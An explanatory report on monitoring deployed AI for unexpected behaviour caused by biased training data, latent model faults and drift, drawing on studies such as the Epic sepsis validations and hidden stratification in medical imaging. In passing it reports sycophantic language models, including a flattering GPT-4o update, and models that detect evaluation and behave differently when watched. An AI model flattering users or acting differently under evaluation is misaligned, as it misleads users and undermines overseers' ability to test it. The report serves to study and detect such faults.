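# Detecting unexpected behaviour in deployed AI caused by training-data bias or model failure

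## What counts as unexpected behaviour, and how do biased data and model failure produce it?

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in real use. One of its purposes is to find behaviour that nobody intended and that testing before release did not reveal. These systems fall into two broad groups. Predictive models score or classify cases. For example, a bank's model estimates whether a borrower will repay, and a hospital's model estimates whether a scan shows a tumour. Language models produce text in reply to requests in ordinary words, and some also take actions such as running software. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service. The same organisation may do both.

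*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts monitoring into six categories. Unexpected behaviour belongs mainly to functionality monitoring, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. To check this, someone must first have stated what the system is intended to do.

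### What the term covers

Unexpected behaviour is a departure from what the developer or deployer intended and documented. Without documentation, two people can look at the same output and disagree about whether anything is wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim that a system is reliable means something only alongside a definition of failure, a statement of the users, inputs and conditions the system is for, and evidence. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, ties a system's "intended purpose" to what its provider (roughly, the developer) has written in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so on that reading the documented intention includes promises made in a brochure.

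For language models, the documents are longer and more general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public account of how its models should behave, and one reason it gives for publishing that account is to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Anthropic gave much the same reason in January 2026 for publishing a constitution for its model Claude. Neither company claims that its models already conform. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do, so some of the departures users find are behaviours that training has not yet brought into line with the text. No such document can cover every case, so somebody must sometimes judge what the developer would have wanted, and others may dispute that judgement.

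The definition excludes misuse and attack. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a purpose its developer did not intend; in an attack, somebody manipulates the system itself, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that it processes. Rao and colleagues place both under security monitoring, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk. The distinction between misuse and malfunction is not always clear. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes tools that estimate a person's likelihood of committing a future crime, which people in the justice system have also used to help decide the length of sentences. Such a model may work just as it did in testing, even though its use has changed. The AI Act calls such a change "reasonably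 foreseeable misuse" when it results from predictable human behaviour. A deployer who monitored only the model's outputs would not detect the change, and would also have to monitor how people use those outputs.

Ordinary random error also does not count as unexpected behaviour. No model is right every time, and a developer who documents an error rate of 5% has told users to expect errors. A pattern in the errors is the evidence of a fault. NIST's guidance on bias in AI (2022) defines statistical bias as systematic distortion, whereas random error can distort any single result but balances out on average. Language models call for extra care because, as Rao and colleagues note, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. One strange reply may be a rare chance output, so testers need to measure how often such replies occur and which inputs produce them.

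Behaviour can count as unexpected without causing harm. By contrast, in 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which a system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. A model can behave differently from its documentation for months before anyone is harmed, and monitoring is most useful during that time.

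### How a model learns

A developer starts from a collection of examples. In the commonest arrangement each example pairs an input *x*, such as a photograph or an application form, with a label *y*, the recorded right answer. The model is a mathematical function *f* with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training adjusts them to make the average error over the examples as small as possible. In the notation of Suresh and Guttag, training searches for the *f* that minimises

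$$E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[\,J(f(x),y)\,]$$

Here *J* is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output *f(x)* gets further from the label *y*, and *P̂* is the distribution of the training examples. The developer then tests the finished model on data not used in training.

Much of what goes wrong can be seen in the formula. The average is taken over the training examples, which may differ from the people the model is later used on. The penalty compares the output with the label, so if the labels are consistently wrong, a model that reproduces their errors still does well in training.

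Developers first train a language model the same way, using the next fragment of a text as the label. They then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, people or another program give each one a score (the reward signal), and training shifts the parameters towards outputs that score higher.

### Bias in the data and the feedback

Training-data bias is a systematic gap between the training data and the world or purpose that the model should serve. Suresh and Guttag consider the phrase too broad to be useful, with good reason, because causes that look alike from outside need different repairs. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects photographs of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. A colleague finds that his model for rating job candidates underrates women, but the same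 remedy doesn't help. More data improved the smile detector because it had lacked examples, whereas the hiring model had learned from scores given by human assessors, and further scores from the same source had the same bias.

Like the smile detector, a model can perform badly on a group that is rare in its training data. Training minimises average error, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight, and poor performance on that group barely raises the average. This can happen even when the sample matches the population, if the group is a small minority. The sampling may also be skewed. Data from smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag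 cite a study by Shankar and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan and India.

Adding training examples helps less when the same input can call for different answers in different groups. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes. A model that treats a given HbA1c value the same way for everyone may not work well for any group, even if the training data includes equal numbers of patients from each.

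Labels can preserve past prejudice, as the hiring scores did, and in medicine this can be less obvious. Women are more likely than men to be misdiagnosed or left undiagnosed when they have a condition in which self-reported pain is a symptom. Diagnosis records are therefore a skewed measure of who has the condition, and a model trained on them will miss some of the same women that doctors missed.

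Even accurate data can conflict with a system's purpose. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure, yet Google changed its results to show a higher proportion. Whether showing 5% is a fault depends on what the search is for, which more accurate data can't settle.

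Bias also comes from training a model on a convenient stand-in for the true target. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers of crime-prediction models often use arrests. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, and the same conduct leads to more arrests there. A stand-in does damage when its errors differ between groups. Purely random errors would matter little, because with enough data the model's parameters would settle where correct measurements would have put them. Developers of medical models risk the same bias when they use the cost of a patient's care to measure illness.

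Bias can also enter during later training, through feedback. In another example from Suresh and Guttag, a factory monitors one group of workers more strictly than the rest, so supervisors record more mistakes in that group, which then seems to justify stricter monitoring. A predictive model that retrains on the results of its own decisions can enter the same loop. In a language model, bias can enter through the reward signal. If the people who score replies tend to prefer those that agree with them, training makes agreeable replies more common, whether or not they are correct. Rao and colleagues list sycophantic behaviour among the problems that have surfaced after deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, and says it treats these cases as serious bugs.

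### Failure in the model and in the software around it

Other faults lie in what the model learns from its data, or in the software that supplies its inputs. Training favours any pattern that lowers the average error, including one that holds only by accident. Suppose most of the faulty benefit applications in a training set came through one local office, whose old scanner left a grey margin on every page. A grey margin then predicts a faulty application, and the model may learn to depend on it. Its answers will look right as long as the scanner stays in use. OpenAI describes the same mechanism in language models, which can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations that differ from training. Pan and colleagues list reliance on surface cues among the causes of brittle behaviour, and say a practical symptom is that the output changes a great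 deal when the input is only paraphrased.

The dependence on the grey margin is a latent failure, a fault that exists from release but stays hidden until certain inputs or conditions reveal it. One could equally call it a bias in the data. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their categories overlap and that one application may suffer from any combination of them.

Models also give wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. NIST attributes some bias to algorithms that train on one type of data and cannot extrapolate beyond it. A simple classifier has no output for flagging unfamiliar inputs, so it scores a blank page just as it would a completed form, and the score can be high. A language model may respond to an unfamiliar input with fluent text, and OpenAI accepts that no training process can cover the rare situations that appear only when very many people use a model. These errors may not be obvious.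 In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. They count this mainly as a failure of the technical component.

In other cases the model itself is sound. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the larger system that makes it useful: the data sources, the code that prepares the data, the servers, the application and the people who act on the results. Errors in data preparation can reach the model unnoticed. If a software change puts annual income into a field that used to hold monthly income, nothing crashes, and the model calculates a valid-looking score from the wrong number.

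Sometimes a system fails even though no single part appears to be at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician accepts. The repair is wrong, but someone who inspected the retrieval software, the model and the technician's work separately could find nothing broken.

### Faults from the first day and faults that begin later

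Faults from skewed labels and under-represented groups are usually present from release. Others appear later, through drift or an update. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when a large factory closes and a benefit office receives a wave of applications from people with long work histories. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, such as when a new law extends a benefit to students and applications that officers used to reject become valid. An update can have as large an effect in an afternoon, even if it doesn't change the model. Pan and colleagues warn that a change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow may invalidate evidence from the previous configuration.

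How the behaviour can be detected depends on whether it began after release or was present from the first day. If it began after release, the deployer can use the early weeks as a baseline and look for departures from it. If it was present from the first day, the baseline contains the fault and a chart of weekly results stays flat. The deployer could instead compare one subgroup (cases that share some feature) with another, the measured rate with the documented one, or the model's outputs with an independent check of the same cases.

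Latent failures fall between the two. The model has depended on the grey margin since release, but its wrong answers start on the day the office replaces its scanner. A before-and-after comparison can catch them, but an investigator who looks for a change in the model won't find one.

### A benefit office as a running example

Suppose a public agency uses a model to screen 10,000 benefit applications a week. An officer examines each application the model flags and decides within four weeks whether anything is wrong with it. Nobody checks the rest. The agency therefore learns, after a delay, which sound applications the model flagged, but never which faulty ones it missed.

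The agency's main measure is the false-flag rate, which is the number of applications flagged and later cleared, divided by all applications. The textbook false-positive rate divides by the number of sound applications instead, which the agency cannot know because it never examines unflagged applications. The agency believes that the false-flag rate is 5% for everyone, or 500 of the 10,000 applications it receives each week. One group submits 500 of those applications, and its rate has been 8% since release, so it has 40 false flags a week instead of the 25 expected at 5%. If the rate for all other applicants is exactly 5%, the agency's total is 515 false flags a week and its overall rate is 5.15%.

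Any one of those 40 flags is the kind of error the agency expects. If its documentation specifies the same rate for all applicants, the 40 together are unexpected behaviour, which can occur without anyone misusing or attacking the system. The figure is consistent with several causes. Members of the group may be rare in the training data. Officers may have questioned their applications too readily in earlier years, which biased the labels. A field may also be lost before it reaches the model from a form that the group uses more than others do.

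Retraining on the officers' decisions could make the problem worse. All the new labels would come from flagged applications, and officers would find more faults in this group partly because the model flags more of its applications. The rate has been 8% since the first week, so comparing this month's figures with last month's would show no change.

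## Why do tests before release miss it?

Suppose the benefit agency had tested its model before release on 1,000 past applications with known correct answers. About 50 would have come from the group that submits 5% of applications. At the group's actual false-flag rate of 8%, the agency would expect four false flags among those 50, compared with two or three at the intended rate of 5%. But a group with a 5% rate would produce four or more about a quarter of the time by chance, so the agency could not have reliably distinguished the two rates. The test would have been even less likely to reveal a fault that appears once in thousands of cases.

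### Rare behaviour

Let *p* be the probability that a behaviour occurs in a single use, and *n* the number of test items. The probability that one item does not show the behaviour is 1 − *p*, and the probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A test of 1,000 items has a 9.5% chance of showing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If people use the system a million times a day, the behaviour occurs about 100 times a day.

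The formula also gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs if testing doesn't find it. If (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, a clean test would be only 5% likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a behaviour does not occur in *n* trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

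| Test items | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if no case appears | Cases a day at that bound, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.003% | 30 |

A person or program has to judge each of those items, so large tests are expensive. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that each item is an independent draw from real use. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions carry less information than a thousand separate questions. If a fault appears only with kinds of input that the test set lacks, adding more items of the same kinds will not reveal it.

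### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a very large test can fail to distinguish two models that will behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept out of training. The researchers trained the same model on the same data many times, changing only the seed, a number that determines random choices in training such as the starting values of the parameters. They then gave the trained models stress tests, which used inputs that differed from the training data in ways that matter in practice.

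They trained 50 copies of one image classifier this way. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

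The result held in systems closer to real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. One hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, built to rate how similar two sentences are, all agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But they differed widely in how closely their links between gender and occupation matched the real share of women in each occupation (correlations of 0.3 to 0.7).

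The most worrying result came from 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Hospitals using these two versions would have received different warnings for no medical reason.

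Some of the evidence is weaker. In a model for skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain the variation in all but one type, and D'Amour and colleagues called that analysis exploratory. The largest language model they trained had 340 million parameters, which is small today, so the experiments don't show how wide the spread is in current systems. They expected their method to understate the problem, since developers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

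Their practical advice still seems logically right to me: a stress-test result is evidence about the particular model tested, so a developer who retrains that model has to run the stress tests again, even if the ordinary score stays the same.

### Weak subgroups inside a good average

A high average score can also hide a subgroup on which a model does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model built to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It measured the model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

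The model's overall AUC for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 0.87. When a radiologist reviewed its errors, he noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and found that the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected the model's performance on those cases. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

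The drain is a shortcut, like the grey margin in the benefit office, and held-out data from the same hospitals could not expose it because the same association held there. Models can also fail on subgroups without such a shortcut. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The test set contained 38 subtle fractures.

Later research supports the finding, with some limits. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated only one as known. Comparing accuracy by the known mark missed a much larger gap caused by the other mark. A program that grouped similar images found that gap without being told about either mark. On unaltered X-rays, the program found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Breaking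 the results down by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

The figures from real images need caution because nobody knows the true subgroups in those images. The program also sorts cases partly by the model's own predictions, which may widen the gaps. In a set of skin images, it found a group of 738 lesions that the model classified with 5% accuracy. Only 17 were malignant, so the model must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. The group could be little more than the model's false alarms, and a doctor would still have to work out what the lesions have in common.

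Another approach is to estimate the missing attributes from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, did this for eye, skin and chest images and report disparities that recorded attributes alone had missed. Their method needs a small set of images already labelled with the attributes, so someone must first have thought of them. Searching for groups in a model's internal representation avoids that requirement. However, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to discard details such as how a machine took the image, and those details may be what separates the failures from the successes.

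### The Epic sepsis model

Test data as a whole can also differ from the data where a model is used. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic built and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

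*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. It found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. A different alert threshold would have traded missed cases against false alarms without changing the AUC.

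Much of the gap came from how sepsis cases were labelled. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. The Michigan definition is more relevant to a hospital that wants early warning.

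In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for a hospital full of very sick people.

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and adjustable to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems while the old version ran silently for comparison. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, the results were consistent with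 Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set its alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from one hospital could fail badly at another. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. These results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt such orders. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

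### Would better testing be enough?

Better testing would have caught several of these failures. A hospital can run a model silently on its own patients before anyone acts on the scores. Such a trial, using a clinical definition of sepsis, would have exposed the first Epic model's flaws. Testing the X-ray model separately on patients without drains would have exposed its weakness. Developers can also train several copies of a model and stress-test each one. The repair is sometimes simple. D'Amour and colleagues found that a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

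Most of these remedies require someone to know what to test for. A radiologist noticed the drains only by looking through the errors, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments and unfamiliar diseases can make any list of subgroups obsolete. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another, since D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often barely related. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's release tests had not measured this fault.

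Tests before release cannot catch other failures because their causes do not exist yet. No trial in 2018 could have included COVID-19 patients. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mainly at Google, that real questions often differ dramatically from those in test sets, and that people change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model. Developers can make test questions more realistic by replaying past conversations through a new model, but those conversations took place with an older one. Rao and colleagues point out that some language models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently in use.

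A week's silent trial at the benefit office could have revealed the group's 8% rate of false flags if officers had examined every flagged application, because chance would rarely produce 40 false flags where the agency expected 25. It would have missed the model's dependence on the grey margin. To find that fault, a tester would have needed some reason to suspect the margins, and would have had to crop them from the scanned pages.

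## Which signals show trouble when the right answer arrives late or never?

The benefit office learns within four weeks whether a flagged application was sound, but many deployers wait much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud detection and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where a lender cannot be sure of repayment until the loan ends. When the answer is late or never arrives, a deployer has to rely on other signals, meaning quantities or reports that people can collect in live use and that may indicate a fault.

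The signals that show harm most directly tend to arrive last. The table lists signals from most to least direct, with timings for the benefit office.

| Signal | When the office has it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked outcomes | Up to four weeks later | Wrong flags, whatever their cause | Faults in unflagged applications |
| Overrides and appeals | Days to months later | Errors that somebody noticed and disputed | Plausible errors, and people who don't appeal |
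| Outputs and confidence | The same day | Sudden changes in how many cases the model flags, or in how sure it is | Confident errors, and errors that cancel out |
| Inputs | The same day | New kinds of applicant, form or document | Changed rules, and faults present since release |
| Data pipeline | Within minutes | Missing, late or malformed data | Wrong values in a valid format |

### Outcomes and human decisions

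By the time officers finish reviewing one week's flagged applications, the model has screened another 40,000. Early decisions are not a fair sample of the whole week's, because officers probably clear the simple cases first. To use them, the office would have to compare this month's results after one week with last month's at the same point.

An overall figure can also hide a change. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text hosted by the EU, cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which a drift detector picked up a large shift in the data caused by COVID-19, but overall accuracy did not reveal it. This result favours the detector only if the shift did harm, and the steady accuracy may mean that the model handled the changed data well.

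An override is a staff member's decision to reject the model's output. At the benefit office, an officer who clears a flag both overrides the model and supplies the checked outcome. In a hospital, a doctor may dismiss a warning within minutes but not learn for days whether the patient was ill. A rise in overrides is therefore an early signal, but it could also come from new staff, a heavier workload or a change of policy.

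Appeals come from the people a decision affects, so they point to real harm. But they are a skewed sample, because someone with little time or no adviser may accept a wrong refusal, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. Complaints can still reveal kinds of fault that no measure covers.

### Outputs and confidence

The simplest output signal is the share of applications that the model flags. If that share doubles overnight, something has changed. But the share can stay level while the model gets worse, because extra false flags may offset extra missed faults.

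Many models also attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match its results, so that 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The average confidence of a calibrated model is then an estimate of its accuracy, and it requires no labels. For four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{0.9+0.8+0.7+0.6}{4}=0.75$$

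Concept drift makes this estimate wrong. Suppose the first answer, with a confidence of 0.9, marks a student's application as invalid, and a new law then extends the benefit to students. The chance that this answer is right falls to about 0.1, which lowers expected accuracy to 55%. The student's form looks the same, so the model's confidence doesn't change and the estimate stays at 75%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy under every kind of data shift using only old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs. Estimating accuracy also requires an assumption that determines how the right answers depend on the new inputs.

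One method of estimating a deployed model's error rate without live labels works well for some kinds of change in the data. It first uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of answers below it equals the model's error rate. In live use, the share of answers below that threshold is the estimated error rate. On photographs that differed naturally from the training set, this method misjudged accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, while average confidence misjudged it by 18, or 6 after calibration. Both estimates were worst when the new images showed subpopulations absent from training, which is the kind of case a biased training set leaves out. There, even after calibration, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points for the threshold method and from 22 to 30 for average confidence.

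Rare classes cause a related problem. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when class sizes are unequal. Their estimator therefore calibrates each class separately. Without that step, a model could look well calibrated overall because most applications are sound, yet be badly overconfident about the few faulty ones.

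Other recent methods add a reference besides the model's own confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that data shift amplifies a model's biases in any estimate based only on its outputs, and combines those outputs with predictions from a second, general-purpose model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference. Most of its error-rate estimates came within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. Either reference can be wrong, because the second model may share the first one's mistakes and the true mix of classes may have changed since training.

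Choosing between models may be easier than estimating how accurate any of them is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for a new hospital without labelled data, and the ranking closely matched the true one (rank correlation up to 0.943). Such a ranking could help a hospital choose the best model, but it wouldn't show whether that model was accurate enough.

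### Inputs and the data pipeline

Input signals compare the cases arriving now with a reference set, such as the training data or the first weeks of use. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The deployer divides an input into categories or ranges and calculates

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum (a-e)\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

where *e* is the expected share of cases in a category, taken from the reference set, and *a* is the actual share now. In every category the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another.

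Suppose paper applications rise from 20% to 35% of the total, and online applications fall from 80% to 65%. The paper term is 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.084 and the online term is −0.15 × ln(0.65/0.80) ≈ 0.031, so the PSI is about 0.115. Solozobov reports that a common industry rule of thumb is to treat values above 0.2 as significant, so this shift would not set off an alarm.

The index measures the size of a change but not whether it does harm. A deployer with labelled results for each category can estimate the effect on accuracy by re-weighting those results to match the new mix. If the model was right on 80% of paper applications and 95% of online ones in testing, its expected accuracy falls from 92% to 89.75% as the share of paper applications rises. This calculation holds only if the model's accuracy on each kind of application has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution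 Shift* (2026) covers the harder case in which the population changes and data faults occur at the same time. At the benefit office, for example, an increase in paper forms might come with more poor scans.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on a continuous quantity, such as income, without dividing it into ranges. For each value, it calculates the share of cases at or below that value in the reference set and in the new data, then takes the largest gap between the two shares.

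Pipeline checks are simpler: software can count the records that arrive, the empty fields and the values outside a permitted range. If annual income replaces monthly income, a range check should catch it before the model has scored many applications. It would miss a smaller error, such as last year's income in place of this year's. Naveed and colleagues also list training-serving skew, a fault in which the software prepares the same data differently in training and in live use. This fault can exist from the first day, and an engineer can find it without waiting for an outcome by sending one application through both sets of code and comparing the results.

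### How well shift detectors work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an early systematic comparison of shift detectors. They trained image classifiers, then altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of a category. The best detector compared the classifier's output scores on old and new images. It caught 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. When only a tenth of the images were affected, it caught 25% from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. A fault that affects a small group would therefore be hard to find this way, even with a lot of data.

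Some of the shifts the detector found were harmless. In one test, it correctly flagged new photographs that showed familiar objects from unfamiliar angles, but the classifier was no less accurate on them. Large samples make such harmless detections more common, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues' study of supply-chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

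Small batches cause another kind of false alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Chance explains much of this. When the reference set is large, random variation alone gives an average PSI of roughly the number of ranges minus one, divided by the batch size. With ten ranges and 50 records, that is 0.18 for every field, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2, and Singh monitored 14 fields. The KS test gave few false alarms and detected up to 90% of the drift that Singh added to people's ages, whereas a test that compared all fields together missed nearly all of it. The exact figures may be unreliable because they come from one data set, and because the tables show the same number of false alarms with and without a statistical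 correction that Singh says reduces them.

Newer tests on other kinds of data also give mixed results. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches generally improved detection, but the gain varied widely by model and method. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested models that screen text for harmful content. The shift detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 test runs, but in 106 of them it did so before the shift began or also raised an alarm on a matching stream of text with no shift.

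A detector that responded only to harmful shifts would be more useful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues built one from disagreement between models (*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, 2025). They train the last layer of a network so that it yields many slightly different versions of the model. On familiar data, they repeatedly measure how often the most divergent version disagrees with the main model to find the normal range. In live use, disagreement above that range triggers an alarm. In tests that included hospital records, they report few false alarms from harmless shifts. Their mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift, as Garg and colleagues proved it must.

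No detector that reads only inputs and outputs can find concept drift that leaves both unchanged. Solozobov altered data on 1.37 million loans in two ways. Changing the inputs raised the population stability index (PSI) by as much as 1.84, while changing only the recorded outcomes left every measure unchanged. The second result confirms the logic but adds no new evidence, since the monitor never read the outcomes. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) found the same limit in fraud data and warns that confidence-based estimates typically overstate a model's performance during such drift.

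Nearly all of these results come from simulated shifts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that researchers usually don't know when drift began in real data, so they can't check whether an alarm came at the right time. There is also little evidence from practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live use. Only two of the review's 94 sources cover monitoring for concept drift.

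### Bias that was there from the start

Even a perfectly tuned drift alarm can miss a bias that has been present since release, because it detects only change. If the mix of cases stays the same, every *a* in the PSI formula equals its *e*, so every logarithm is zero and so is the index, however badly the model handles some of those cases. At the benefit office, the share of applications flagged, the model's average confidence and the inputs could all stay level for years, setting off no alarm, while one group's false-flag rate stood at 8%.

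Using the training data as the reference helps a little, because it can reveal a group that the training set under-represented. But PSI is a weak test for small groups. If the group makes up 1% of the training examples and 5% of live applications, the index for group membership is only about 0.066. That is lower than the 0.115 from the rise in paper applications, which might be harmless.

A model's confidence doesn't help detect bias that officers' past decisions introduced into the labels. If the model is calibrated on those decisions, its confidence is the probability that an officer would agree with it, and the officers' mistakes count as right answers in its estimated accuracy.

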